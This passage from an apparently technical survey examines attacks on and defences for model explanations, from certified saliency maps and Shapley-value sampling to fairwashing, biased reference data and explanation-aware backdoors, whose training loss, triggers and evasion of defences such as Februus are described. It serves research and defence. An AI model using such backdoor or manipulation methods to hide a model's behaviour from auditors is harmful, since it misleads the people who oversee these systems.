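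SmoothGrad also averages over noise, but Levine and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it. With the usual 50 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, each estimated average could be wrong by 0.395 at 95% confidence, so two pixels' scores would have to be at least 0.79 apart before any guarantee about their order was possible. Using 8,192 copies cut the error to 0.031, but the bounds were still too weak. They therefore changed the explanation. For each noisy copy, their Sparsified SmoothGrad gives a score of 1 to a fixed share of the pixels, those with the largest gradients, and 0 to the rest. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it scored 1. This spread the averages out and gave much stronger guarantees.

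Their ImageNet certificates covered attacks of up to ρ = 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attack of this size, spread equally over a 224 by 224 colour image, would change each value by about a fiftieth of one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

### Certificates for single pixels

A doctor can't use a guarantee about overlap to decide which part of the map to trust. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) has the same limitation, because it bounds how far the map as a whole can change. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately. They label the top K% of pixels "important" in each noisy copy and the rest "unimportant". If a pixel gets the same label with a probability above 75%, they certify that label. Otherwise they leave the pixel grey.

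An attack of size R = σΦ⁻¹(0.75) could lower that probability from 75% to 50% but no further, so the majority label can't change. With their default noise of σ = 0.15, R is 0.10. They also certified radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require noise of about 0.25 and 0.33 by the same formula. More noise left more pixels grey for most explainers.

They used only 100 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, so they could certify nothing when they raised the required probability to 95%. A pixel whose true probability is exactly 95% would get the same label in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time. That is more than the allowed 0.1%, so even a unanimous result would not be enough.

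Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on 100 ImageNet images with five networks, including ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They could certify almost nothing at the level of input pixels for the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE did much better. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the effect on the output. It used 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying a map with 100 noisy copies takes about 600,000 network evaluations.

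The certified map also loses detail. It marks each pixel as important, unimportant or grey, so a viewer can't tell if one important pixel scored ten times higher than another. Anani and colleagues recover some of the ranking by overlaying maps for several values of K. For a photograph of a fish, the relevance-propagation map marked the whole fish at K = 50% and only its eye at K = 5%.

A high certification rate doesn't make a map informative. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the input, they could certify nearly every pixel. But the maps showed almost the same grid for every image, and in a collage of four photographs they located the right one no better than chance.

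The certified radii are also small compared with the attacks in earlier experiments. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 8/255 moves it more than a hundred times as far as the default radius of 0.10 allows. The interval method covers larger attacks, but on much smaller images and networks. Its limit of 0.025 per value allows a distance of up to about 1.2 on a small colour image from the medical datasets.

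### Does the prediction survive a larger explanation?

"Stability" has another meaning in some of this literature. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if adding more features doesn't change the model's prediction. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the patches that LIME selected were enough for a transformer to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef".

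The 2023 method proves that adding up to r features can't change the prediction. It replaces the model with an average of its outputs over random copies of the input that keep each feature with probability λ. The guarantee can't extend beyond 1/(2λ) features, so even at λ = 0.25 it covers at most two. The averaged model is also less accurate than the original.

Jin and colleagues instead estimate the share of random additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, they need

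N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, N is 1,060, whatever the size of the model, and the model needs no smoothing. If the auditor only wants to show that at most 5% of additions change the prediction, 90 samples are enough, provided that none of them does.

This guarantee covers patches added to the explanation at random, but an attacker can choose which patches to add. Jin and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and selected 49 as the explanation. There are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the others, so if 5% of these were harmful, an attacker would still have over 26,000 to choose from. The test also keeps the explanation fixed and checks the prediction, so it can't show whether an altered image would produce a different heat map.

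### Bounds for explainers that remove features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive bounds for SHAP, RISE and similar explainers without adding noise. For Shapley values,

‖g(f, x) − g(f, x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · C · ‖x − x′‖

where d is the number of features and C depends on the model and on how the explainer fills in missing features. Let L be the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance. If the replacement values ignore the known features, C = L. If they depend on the known features, C = L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For RISE, √d replaces 2√d.

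For max(x₁, x₂), L is 1. The step from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) has length 0.02, so Shapley values with a baseline of zero can change by at most 0.057. They change by 0.016, while the gradient changes by 1.41. Shapley values depend on the model's outputs, not its slopes, so training that makes predictions less sensitive should also make Shapley values more stable. Lin and colleagues found that weight decay had this effect on a wine-quality dataset and on MNIST.

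They call their bounds conservative. L has to hold over the whole input space, even if the model is much flatter near a particular applicant. L is also hard to compute for a realistic network.

| Work | Limit on the change | What the proof bounds | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | ε for each input value, γ for each weight | Each feature's gradient | None |
| Levine and colleagues | Distance of the input change | Overlap of the top pixels | Small, set in advance |
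| Anani and colleagues | Distance of the input change | Majority label of each certified pixel | 0.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Number of features added at random | How often the prediction stays the same | Small, set in advance |
| Lin and colleagues | Distance of the input change, or difference between two models | Total change in the scores | None, if the constants are correct |

The interval method certifies the deployed network's own gradient, usually after retraining. The smoothing methods work with a model that cannot be retrained, but they certify the averaged map, not the original one.

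### When the owner swaps the model

A proof that an explanation is robust to input changes doesn't cover an owner who swaps the model, because it compares two explanations of the same model. The bank that hid gender behind its tax column has a linear score, so the gradient is constant. The interval method would certify that gradient with ranges of zero width, however large ε is, even though it makes gender look negligible.

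The interval method's certificate for weight changes doesn't help here either. It covers changes up to a set percentage of each weight, and the bank's original weight on taxes was zero, so it covers no change to that weight. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that some classifier outside the certified range can always corrupt the gradient.

Lin and colleagues do have a bound for comparing two models:

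‖g(f, x) − g(f′, x)‖ ≤ 2√d · (largest difference between the outputs of f and f′)

If the explainer's replacement values ignore the known features, the largest difference is taken over all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones, and a scaffolding attack can make it arbitrarily large. If the replacement values follow the data's exact conditional distribution, the difference is taken only over real inputs. A scaffolded model that always applied the biased rule to real applicants would then get the same Shapley values as the biased rule itself.

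The scaffolds that Slack and colleagues built against SHAP don't meet this condition, because they gave some real applicants the harmless rule. One real applicant who gets 1 from one model and 0 from the other raises the largest difference to 1. With the 25 features of German Credit, the bound is then 10, which is too large to rule out anything.

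## Does a more stable explanation still describe the model?

Suppose an explainer gives every loan applicant the same scores, 0.6 for income and 0.4 for debt, and never queries the lender's model. No change to the input can move these scores, so the tool would earn a perfect certificate. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure instability as

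max ‖g(f, y) − g(f, x)‖ over all y within distance r of x

and point out that a constant explanation brings this to zero, the best possible value.

Several training losses would reward an explanation that is the same for every input. Explanation-aware adversarial training usually penalises the distance between the maps of a clean and an attacked image, which is zero if all maps are the same. Hessian penalties and the interval penalty of Wicker and colleagues are also zero when the gradient never changes.

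The classification loss rules out some of these solutions. A linear network has a constant gradient, and if it can't classify the images, its classification loss stays high. If it can, the constant gradient describes it correctly. The loss rules out less with GradCAM, because each position in a deep network's last convolutional layer can receive information from most of the image. In principle, a network could copy the same summary of the image to every position and still classify well, but its GradCAM maps would be uniform and wouldn't show where the evidence was.

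A developer can guard against this by comparing the retrained network's maps with the original's, as Hahnemann and colleagues did with their fidelity measure. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) makes a similar comparison while retraining a finished network for at most 10 epochs. It stops early if the highest-scoring features no longer match the original ones, or if performance on clean data falls sharply. The comparison assumes that the original ranking was good, so if the original maps were noisy or manipulated, it preserves the fault.

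Another check, which needs no trusted map, is to randomise some of the network's weights and explain the same image again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on those weights. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the maps before and after. It was 0.17 for the plain gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad, which is reassuring. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62. A heat map that shows only the size of each score can therefore look similar even after the last layer is randomised.

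### Faithful to which model?

Critics of model regularisation can object that the new explanation describes a different model. Suppose a hospital's original network recognised pneumonia partly from a scanner's label in the corner of the X-ray, and the retrained network relies on the lungs. A heat map of the retrained network would not show that the original used the label.

A hospital that deploys the retrained network doesn't need its explanation maps to match the old ones, since an explanation should describe the model that makes the decisions. A large change in the maps may even be desirable if the old network relied on the wrong features.

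The reply fails when somebody wants to understand decisions the old model made. An applicant whom a lender rejected last year needs an explanation of the model the lender used then. If a regulator lets the lender retrain before an audit, the regulator would be examining a model that has not yet been used to reject any applicants.

The deployed model's saliency maps also need more than one kind of test. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. The block blurs each activation map after an early layer, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. It is part of the network that makes the predictions, unlike the softplus copy, which engineers use only for explanations.

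They measured Relative Output Stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's outputs. Lower values are better. The table gives the results for the plain gradient.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing | Clean accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 90%, 80%, 80% |
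| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 91%, 81%, 81% |
| Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 96%, 71%, 67% |

Adversarial training made the maps steadier under random noise but worsened this score on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can change even when the outputs barely do. However, the score is a ratio with output change in the denominator, and adversarial training is designed to make outputs change less, so part of the increase may come from steadier outputs.

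They report that smoothing did not reduce faithfulness on ROAD, a test that removes important pixels and measures the effect on the prediction. In a study with 65 participants, people also found the smoothed maps more sufficient and trustworthy, although people can find a map convincing without knowing what the network used.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) also reports an empirical link between robustness and faithfulness for text classifiers, but notes that its faithfulness measures may not be comprehensive.

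### What smoothing costs

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) treat the two approaches as parts of one problem. They prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model's explanations are already robust. If the model isn't robust, combining it with a kernel (in effect, averaging over nearby inputs) makes its explanations strictly more robust but may also make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

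The first claim holds only under a strict definition of a robust model, since the earlier example x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has robust predictions but an unstable gradient. On a personal website, Tiejin Chen summarises a study of many models ranging from weakly to strongly robust. The study found that a flat loss around the input accounted for robust classification but was the wrong goal for robust explanations.

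The second claim depends on how one measures faithfulness. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measure it by closeness to the unsmoothed map. They prove that SmoothGrad's error by this measure is at most proportional to σ√m, where σ is the noise level and m the number of input values. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error rose steadily with the noise.

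In return, smoothing made the explanations depend less on the training data. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels for the same test image. The overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) was 0.06 for the plain gradient and 0.12 with smoothing. Ye and Farnia say that this stability doesn't imply resistance to attack. They also suggest that someone debugging a misclassification should put fidelity first, while a scientist looking for patterns in the data should prefer stability.

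Yeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion because they judged explanations by the model's outputs:

infidelity = average of [I · g(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

I is a change to the input. The first term is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the bracket after it is the actual fall.

The function max(x₁, x₂) is an example where smoothing can help by this measure. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0), and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47). The table compares the predictions of these two explanations with those of a constant explanation that gives both features zero.

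| Features set to zero | Actual fall | Gradient | SmoothGrad | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Infidelity | | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Smoothing halves the infidelity, and the gradient does barely better than the constant explanation. For tiny changes, however, the gradient is more accurate than SmoothGrad. If x₁ falls by 0.005, the output also falls by 0.005, which the gradient predicts exactly and SmoothGrad underestimates by almost half. Smoothing therefore makes an explanation less accurate about the model's exact slope, but it can better describe how removing features changes the output.

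In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, SmoothGrad cut the plain gradient's instability on MNIST from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the gradient by the input, instability fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity hardly changed (0.25 to 0.24). An explanation they designed to minimise infidelity had an infidelity of only 0.04 on ImageNet, but it was the least stable one they tested there. On MNIST the equivalent explanation was the most stable of its group, so more faithful explanations aren't consistently more or less stable.

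They also asked 16 people to work out whether a model had recognised a bird or frog from the picture or from its caption. People were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 88% with an explanation that minimised infidelity. Each method had 32 answers, so the first two differ by a single answer. The third had an advantage because its design compared the two halves of the image, and the picture was in one half and the caption in the other.

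Median-based smoothing also had mixed results. Gan and colleagues found that their method slightly reduced the faithfulness of RISE and ScoreCAM, a relative of GradCAM, on standard tests that insert or delete important pixels. It increased faithfulness on robust versions of the tests, which they had designed.

### Two features that always match

Realistic sampling can change what an explanation measures even without an attack. Suppose a model has two binary features and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 half the time. The tool has to explain the input (1, 1).

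The Shapley values depend on whether the tool fills in missing features independently of the known ones or conditionally on them, because this choice affects the average output v.

| Known features | v with independent replacement | v with conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. Independent replacement still draws x₁ from the whole dataset, so the average is 0.5. Conditional sampling draws x₁ only from rows where x₂ is 1, and in those rows x₁ is also 1.

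With independent replacement, x₁ raises v by 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ never changes v, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. With conditional sampling, whichever feature joins first raises v by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂.

Researchers disagree about which answer is right. According to Taufiq and colleagues, Frye and colleagues (2021) object that independent replacement makes scores depend on how the model behaves outside the data. In this example, independent replacement queries the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. If the lender swaps the model for one that returns x₂, all real predictions stay the same and the conditional scores stay at 0.25 each, but the independent scores change to 0 and 0.5.

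Janzing and colleagues (2020) defend independent replacement on causal grounds. Someone who wants to know what setting x₂ to 1 does to the output should set it and leave the other input alone. Observing that x₂ is 1 also reveals x₁, and conditional sampling gives x₂ credit for that information. In the notation of causal inference, v(S) should be

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] instead of E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

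where "do" means that someone sets the values and X_S stands for the features in S. Their argument treats features as inputs to a program, where typing a new value into one field doesn't alter another. It also keeps the rule that a feature the model never uses gets a score of zero.

Heskes and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to real-world features, where changing one can change another, so the scores depend on which feature causes the other. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each scores 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. Data in which the two always match can't show which is the cause.

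Compromises also have problems. ManifoldShap sets values as Janzing and colleagues recommend but discards unrealistic queries, so here it also gives 0.25 each. Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies each output by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. Their example is f(x) = exp(x₁²/2) with two independent standard normal features. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model exactly. Averaging over baselines then gives x₁ a score of zero, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

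Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties someone wants an explanation to have. This describes the general dispute fairly, but an auditor often has a more specific question.

### Looking for race among its proxies

Let x₁ be an applicant's postcode and x₂ the applicant's race, in a town where each exactly determines the other. One lender's model uses only the postcode. Independent replacement gives race a score of zero, correctly showing that the model doesn't use that column. Conditional sampling gives race a score of 0.25, which correctly reflects that race predicts the decision.

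A second lender's model uses race and ignores the postcode. Independent replacement now gives race the full 0.5, while conditional sampling again gives 0.25 to each. An auditor who relies on conditional sampling therefore can't distinguish the two lenders.

No test restricted to realistic applicants could tell the two models apart, because they make the same decision about every one of them. The models differ only on combinations of race and postcode that don't exist in the town, and a scaffolding attack can give false answers on exactly those inputs. An auditor who needs to know whether the model reads the race column therefore has to rely on queries that the attack can falsify. Real proxies are less exact, so the models would disagree about some realistic applicants, but there may be few of them.

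More proxies would split race's score among more features, as the copied gender columns did to gender's score under projected gradients. The auditor could add up the scores of race and its proxies, but would have to know which features are proxies. If the auditor is concerned about unequal outcomes, whatever their cause, they can compare approval rates by race without an attribution.

### When the explanation has to offer a way out

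A rejected applicant may care less about how the model works than about what to change to be accepted. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always provide advice on what to change and also be stable.

Suppose a user with features x can move at most a distance δ, perhaps with further limits such as a fixed age. A function u(x, y) measures how useful it would be to move to y, and the user is satisfied if it reaches a threshold τ. For someone who wants a positive classification, u(x, y) can be f(y), with τ = 0. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever a satisfactory y is within reach,

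g(f, x) = α(y − x) for one such y and some α > 0

The scores may therefore point in any useful direction and have any length. If the user has no options, the scores can be anything. For robustness, Fokkema and colleagues require only that the scores change continuously with x, which is weaker than most definitions of stability.

The paper's running example is a website that checks whether a profile picture has enough contrast. In a simplified version, let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, scaled so that the website accepts the picture if x is at most −1 or at least 1. The user can change x by up to 1.2.

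At x = −0.5, the user can reach −1 but not 1, so the score must be negative, meaning "make the background darker". At x = 0.5, it must be positive, meaning "make it lighter". A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between. A user at that point can still reach −1, 1 or both, but a score of zero doesn't tell them which way to move. So any method must either have a discontinuous score or leave some user without a direction.

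Existing methods can fail to give usable advice or fail to be continuous. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is continuous but zero at x = 0, where moving in either direction would help. In tests on pictures, Fokkema and colleagues found a rejected picture for which LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave flat maps that didn't show how to increase the contrast. A counterfactual explanation that points to the nearest accepted picture always gives usable advice, but the advice jumps from a darker background at x = −0.01 to a lighter one at x = 0.01.

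That jump would be a serious failure on a stability test, although either piece of advice would work for both users. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over stability when the two conflict.

By the theorem, a problematic model exists for each suitable measure of usefulness, but not every model is problematic. If the website accepted only pictures with x of at least 1, "make the background lighter" would work for everyone it rejected. More generally, a continuous method exists whenever the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Linear classifiers meet this condition. The conflict also disappears in the contrast example if users can change x by at most 0.8. Users whose pictures have x between −0.2 and 0.2 then couldn't get them accepted, so the score could safely pass through zero there.

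The proof also doesn't rule out stable explanations that serve other purposes. At x = 0, the slope of x² is zero, so SmoothGrad's score describes the model correctly even though it doesn't help the user.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving users several explanations at once. In the contrast example with a limit of 1.2, a user at x = 0.1 would learn that either a darker or a lighter background would work, while a user at x = 0.3 would see only the lighter option. One user can see an option that a similar user doesn't, but the two never get opposite advice.

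## Which defence works against which attacker, and at what cost?

A defender's options depend on what the attacker controls and what the defender can change. A dishonest lender has no reason to regularise its own model to help an auditor. A hospital can retrain its network to make the explanations more stable, but the network may then make more wrong diagnoses.

### How the published defences divide

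Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists 21 works on defence and links 18 of them to attacks they might address. It links five to the scaffolding attack, and all five change how LIME or SHAP chooses, fills in or filters its queries. It links eleven to attacks that make small changes to the input, and seven of those eleven retrain the model. The remaining two of the 18 protect counterfactual explanations.

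Four of the eleven defences don't retrain the deployed model or don't clearly belong to either group. Rieger and Hansen average several explanation methods, Gan and colleagues test the scores of noisy copies of the input, and Liu and colleagues certify explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues adversarially train the explainer, a simple model that imitates the one being explained. Among the seven defences that retrain the model, Wicker and colleagues' is unusual because the survey also links it to an owner's manipulation of the weights, but their certificate covers only weight changes within a set percentage.

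The survey's table links no defence to both the scaffolding attack and altered inputs. Experiments on all five defences against scaffolding used tabular data, while those on ten of the eleven defences against altered inputs used images. The table records only which attacks a defence might address, not whether it worked. Newer work can also focus on one of these attacks, as *SHLIME* (2025) does with the scaffolding attack by Slack and colleagues.

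Some studies have tested both a method repair and a form of regularisation against the same kind of attack. Wang and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and a curvature penalty against altered images. A 2024 study of backdoors, described below, compares a repair made after training with a network trained on smooth activations. Neither study includes realistic sampling.

### When the owner is dishonest

An auditor's main defence against a scaffolded model is to query it with realistic inputs. A regulator could instead require lenders to use smooth models, but the bank that used its tax column to hide gender would still meet that requirement, because its score is linear and therefore smooth.

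Realistic queries work only if the auditor has the model's answers, real records that the lender did not select, and some assurance that the answers come from the model that makes the decisions. Carmichael and Scheirer's check for suspicious answers has the same requirements.

None of this helps if the lender supplies the explanation. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues study model owners who explain an unfair model with a fairer one that imitates it, and find that such explanations can generalise beyond the people who asked for them. A regulator who checks the explanation against decisions about other applicants may therefore find that it still fits.

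Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar attack by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who explained a model for bail decisions with rules that closely matched its predictions but gave misleading reasons. This was possible because the features were correlated. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's user study, people trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender and more when they mentioned features relevant to bail. The auditor can avoid this attack by running the explanation tool instead of accepting the owner's output.

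### When the inputs are altered

When the operator is honest, the model is genuine, but someone may have changed the input. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. *eXIAA* (2025) argues that earlier attacks received little attention because they needed access to the model, control of its weights or several steps. It proposes a black-box attack with fewer requirements.

An operator who has the training data can use a curvature penalty or adversarial training, while one who doesn't can smooth the explanation or average over nearby inputs. Some regularisers make predictions as well as explanations more robust, as Baniecki and Biecek report for a method by Boopathy and colleagues.

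Realistic sampling was a response to a different threat. An image changed by a few brightness levels still looks real, so the operator has no unrealistic queries to discard. Sampling conditionally on the known features can also weaken the guarantee for Shapley values. In the bound by Lin and colleagues, it raises the constant C from L to L + 2BM. If L = 1, B = 1 and M = 0.5, this doubles the change in the scores that the bound allows. But the same sampling tightens their bound against a scaffolded model.

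The operator also has to decide which kind of input attack matters most. Noppel points out that a stable explanation helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction but not the explanation. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat. If the heat map stays on the same region, the operator gets no warning. The operator could require the map to change whenever the predicted class changes, but this would help an attacker who wants to change both.

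### When a supplied model contains a backdoor

A backdoor gives an attacker control of the model before the victim receives it and control of the inputs afterwards. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, plant one by fine-tuning a trained network on ordinary images and on copies that contain a small patch, the trigger. Noppel gives the loss for each image as

(1 − λ) · (classification loss) + λ · D(g(f, x), r(x))

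For an ordinary image, r(x) is the original network's heat map, so nothing looks wrong in testing. For an image with the trigger, r(x) is a map the attacker chooses, such as a fixed shape or the map the same image would have had without the trigger.

A backdoor takes more work to prepare than an altered input but almost none to use. Noppel needed about 90 seconds to alter ten images individually to attack a GradCAM explanation, whereas pasting in the patch that triggers a backdoor is nearly instantaneous.

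In the main experiments, the trigger covered 16 pixels of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image. One backdoored ResNet-20 classified 91.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 91.9% before the attack. It predicted the attacker's class 99.9% of the time when the trigger was present, and its GradCAM maps stayed close to the originals.

An explanation-aware backdoor, which also manipulates the model's explanations, can disable security tools that rely on them. Februus, for example, uses a GradCAM heat map to find the region that most influenced a prediction, then cuts it out and paints over the gap. This reduced a conventional backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6%, but the explanation-aware backdoor still succeeded 99.9% of the time because the heat map no longer pointed to the trigger.

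Mia and Pritom (2025) name backdoors among the notable attacks on explanations in cybersecurity in *Explainable but Vulnerable*. Noppel tested one on an Android malware detector. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without changing how it runs. With the trigger present, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless, and nearly all of the top ten features in its explanation were harmless ones the attacker had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the detector's precision fell from 66% to 57%, so a careful buyer might have noticed more false alarms.

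Method repairs gave little protection once the attacker prepared for them:

- Averaging or comparing explanation methods helped against a backdoor built for one method, but Noppel also built a backdoor that fooled three methods at once.
- SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies made the attack slightly less effective. Including SmoothGrad in the attacker's training restored it.
- Adding noise to the input reduced accuracy on clean images long before it stopped the trigger from working.

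An attacker who doesn't know which explanation method the victim uses still has a harder task, since preparing for every possible method is probably impractical.

Regularisation faces two obstacles. The supplier trains the model, and the trigger isn't a small change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a patch of 16 colour pixels can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to √48, or about 6.9. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by about 1.7.

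### A repair that needs no retraining

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning and Defense Against*, explanation-aware backdoors, change the supplied network without training it again. Their target is batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each value z in a channel as

a · (z − μ)/σ + b

Batch normalisation layers learn two parameters, a and b, during training and store a running mean μ and spread σ. Kadir and colleagues found that these layers can carry much of a backdoor, so they drop a and b and recompute the mean and spread from the images the network is currently processing.

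Against a backdoor that changed both the prediction and the GradCAM map on CIFAR-10, this defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1%. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10% to 84%, and the average error in the heat map fell from 0.35 to 0.04. When the backdoor changed only the explanation, accuracy on clean images stayed at 91%.

The repair was much less reliable when the backdoor targeted plain gradients. On a dataset of traffic signs, one such attack still succeeded 57% of the time. Against another, which didn't change the prediction, the repair reduced accuracy on images with the trigger from 80% to 10%. Kadir and colleagues attribute the weak results to the instability of gradient explanations. This instability can't account for the lost accuracy, because the network doesn't use the explanation to classify images.

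The repair also works best on batches of more than five images. Since the mean and spread depend on the whole batch, an image's prediction and heat map can change with the images processed alongside it. A hospital that explains one scan at a time would have to batch each scan with suitable images or accept a less effective defence.

Kadir and colleagues also attacked networks trained with a softplus activation (β = 5) and found that the backdoors still worked. For the two GradCAM-type explainers, the median rank correlation between the original and attacked maps was below 0.3. Their own repair did better. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a regularised model and another defence, but it covers only one mild form of regularisation.

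Noppel notes that nobody yet knows whether the repair works against an attacker who expects it. Kadir and colleagues found that networks without batch normalisation are also easy to attack, and their repair can't help those networks because it works by replacing batch normalisation. A buyer could insist on an architecture that includes batch normalisation.

General backdoor defences might also help. Fine-pruning removes suspicious neurons and retrains the network on clean data, but *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) reports that it greatly reduces accuracy when clean data are scarce and fails against adaptive attacks. Noppel doubts that fine-pruning would reliably catch a backdoor that changes only the explanation, because it relies on finding neurons that respond strongly to a trigger.

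### When the reference data are biased

SHAP compares an applicant with a set of reference records, so whoever supplies those records can influence the scores. The bank's original linear model has weights of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. If SHAP fills in missing features independently, a feature's score in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average.

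For a man whose income is 4 units above average, gender scores 0.9 and income 0.4 when the reference data contains equal numbers of men and women. If nine out of ten reference records are for men instead, the average gender value becomes 0.8, and gender's score falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. Income now ranks first, although the model and the applicant are unchanged.

Repairing the explanation method and regularising the model both have trouble with this attack. The model already has zero curvature, so regularisation has nothing to reduce. Repairs that replace unrealistic reference records don't help, because every record already describes a real person, and a generator trained on these records would reproduce their imbalance. Giving more weight to records similar to that of the man whose prediction is being explained would make things worse, because it would favour other men.

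The biased sampling by Laberge and colleagues is subtler than using a reference set with 90% men, which would be easy to spot. According to Baniecki and Biecek, it also manipulated SHAP more effectively than their own earlier attack.

The same group attacked partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For a model of heart-attack risk, they could make sex appear to matter or hide its effect by changing the values of three other features in the data behind the plot.

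The survey lists these attacks among those that no defence clearly addresses. In the bank example, the auditor could draw an independent sample. With 100 randomly chosen applicants, average gender would have a standard error of 0.1, so gender's score would be about 0.9, give or take 0.09. The calculation takes little compute, but the auditor needs a source of records that the bank doesn't control.

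### Changing the probabilities but not the decisions

Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, attack LIME by exploiting the difference between a model's probabilities and its predicted class. LIME usually fits its linear model to the probabilities, but accuracy depends only on the predicted class, so the model's owner can change the probabilities a great deal without affecting measured accuracy.

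Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a probability above 0.5, and the model gives these values:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Women | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The lender accepts every man and rejects every woman, so income never changes a decision. But if LIME gives the four cases equal weight, it scores gender at 0.50 and income at 0.48, so the two features would look almost equally important to an auditor. Income can't score higher than gender in this example, but the owner has more freedom on altered copies that match no real applicant.

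Realistic sampling would not correct these scores, because all four cases could be real people. The auditor could instead fit LIME to the decisions, coded as 0 and 1, which gives gender a score of 1 and income a score of 0. But if every query near an applicant gets the same decision, all the scores are zero.

Hegde and colleagues used their attack to make explanations uninformative, to hide the features an unfair model relies on, and to plant a backdoor. They conclude that users can't rely on black-box explanations even when they can verify that the answers come from the right model. Noppel reports that the attacks worked on COMPAS and on images, transferred between ways of perturbing and segmenting the input, and needed only slight changes to fool RISE.

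The attacker could carry out the attack just by poisoning the training data with samples that looked like LIME's altered copies, labelled to produce the desired scores. This seems far more practical than the batch-by-batch poisoning in the master's thesis that Noppel describes. It also affects honest developers, who may train on someone else's data and end up with misleading explanations.

### What each defence costs

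The next table compares the main defences. Computing times come from different hardware and tasks, so they show only rough scale.

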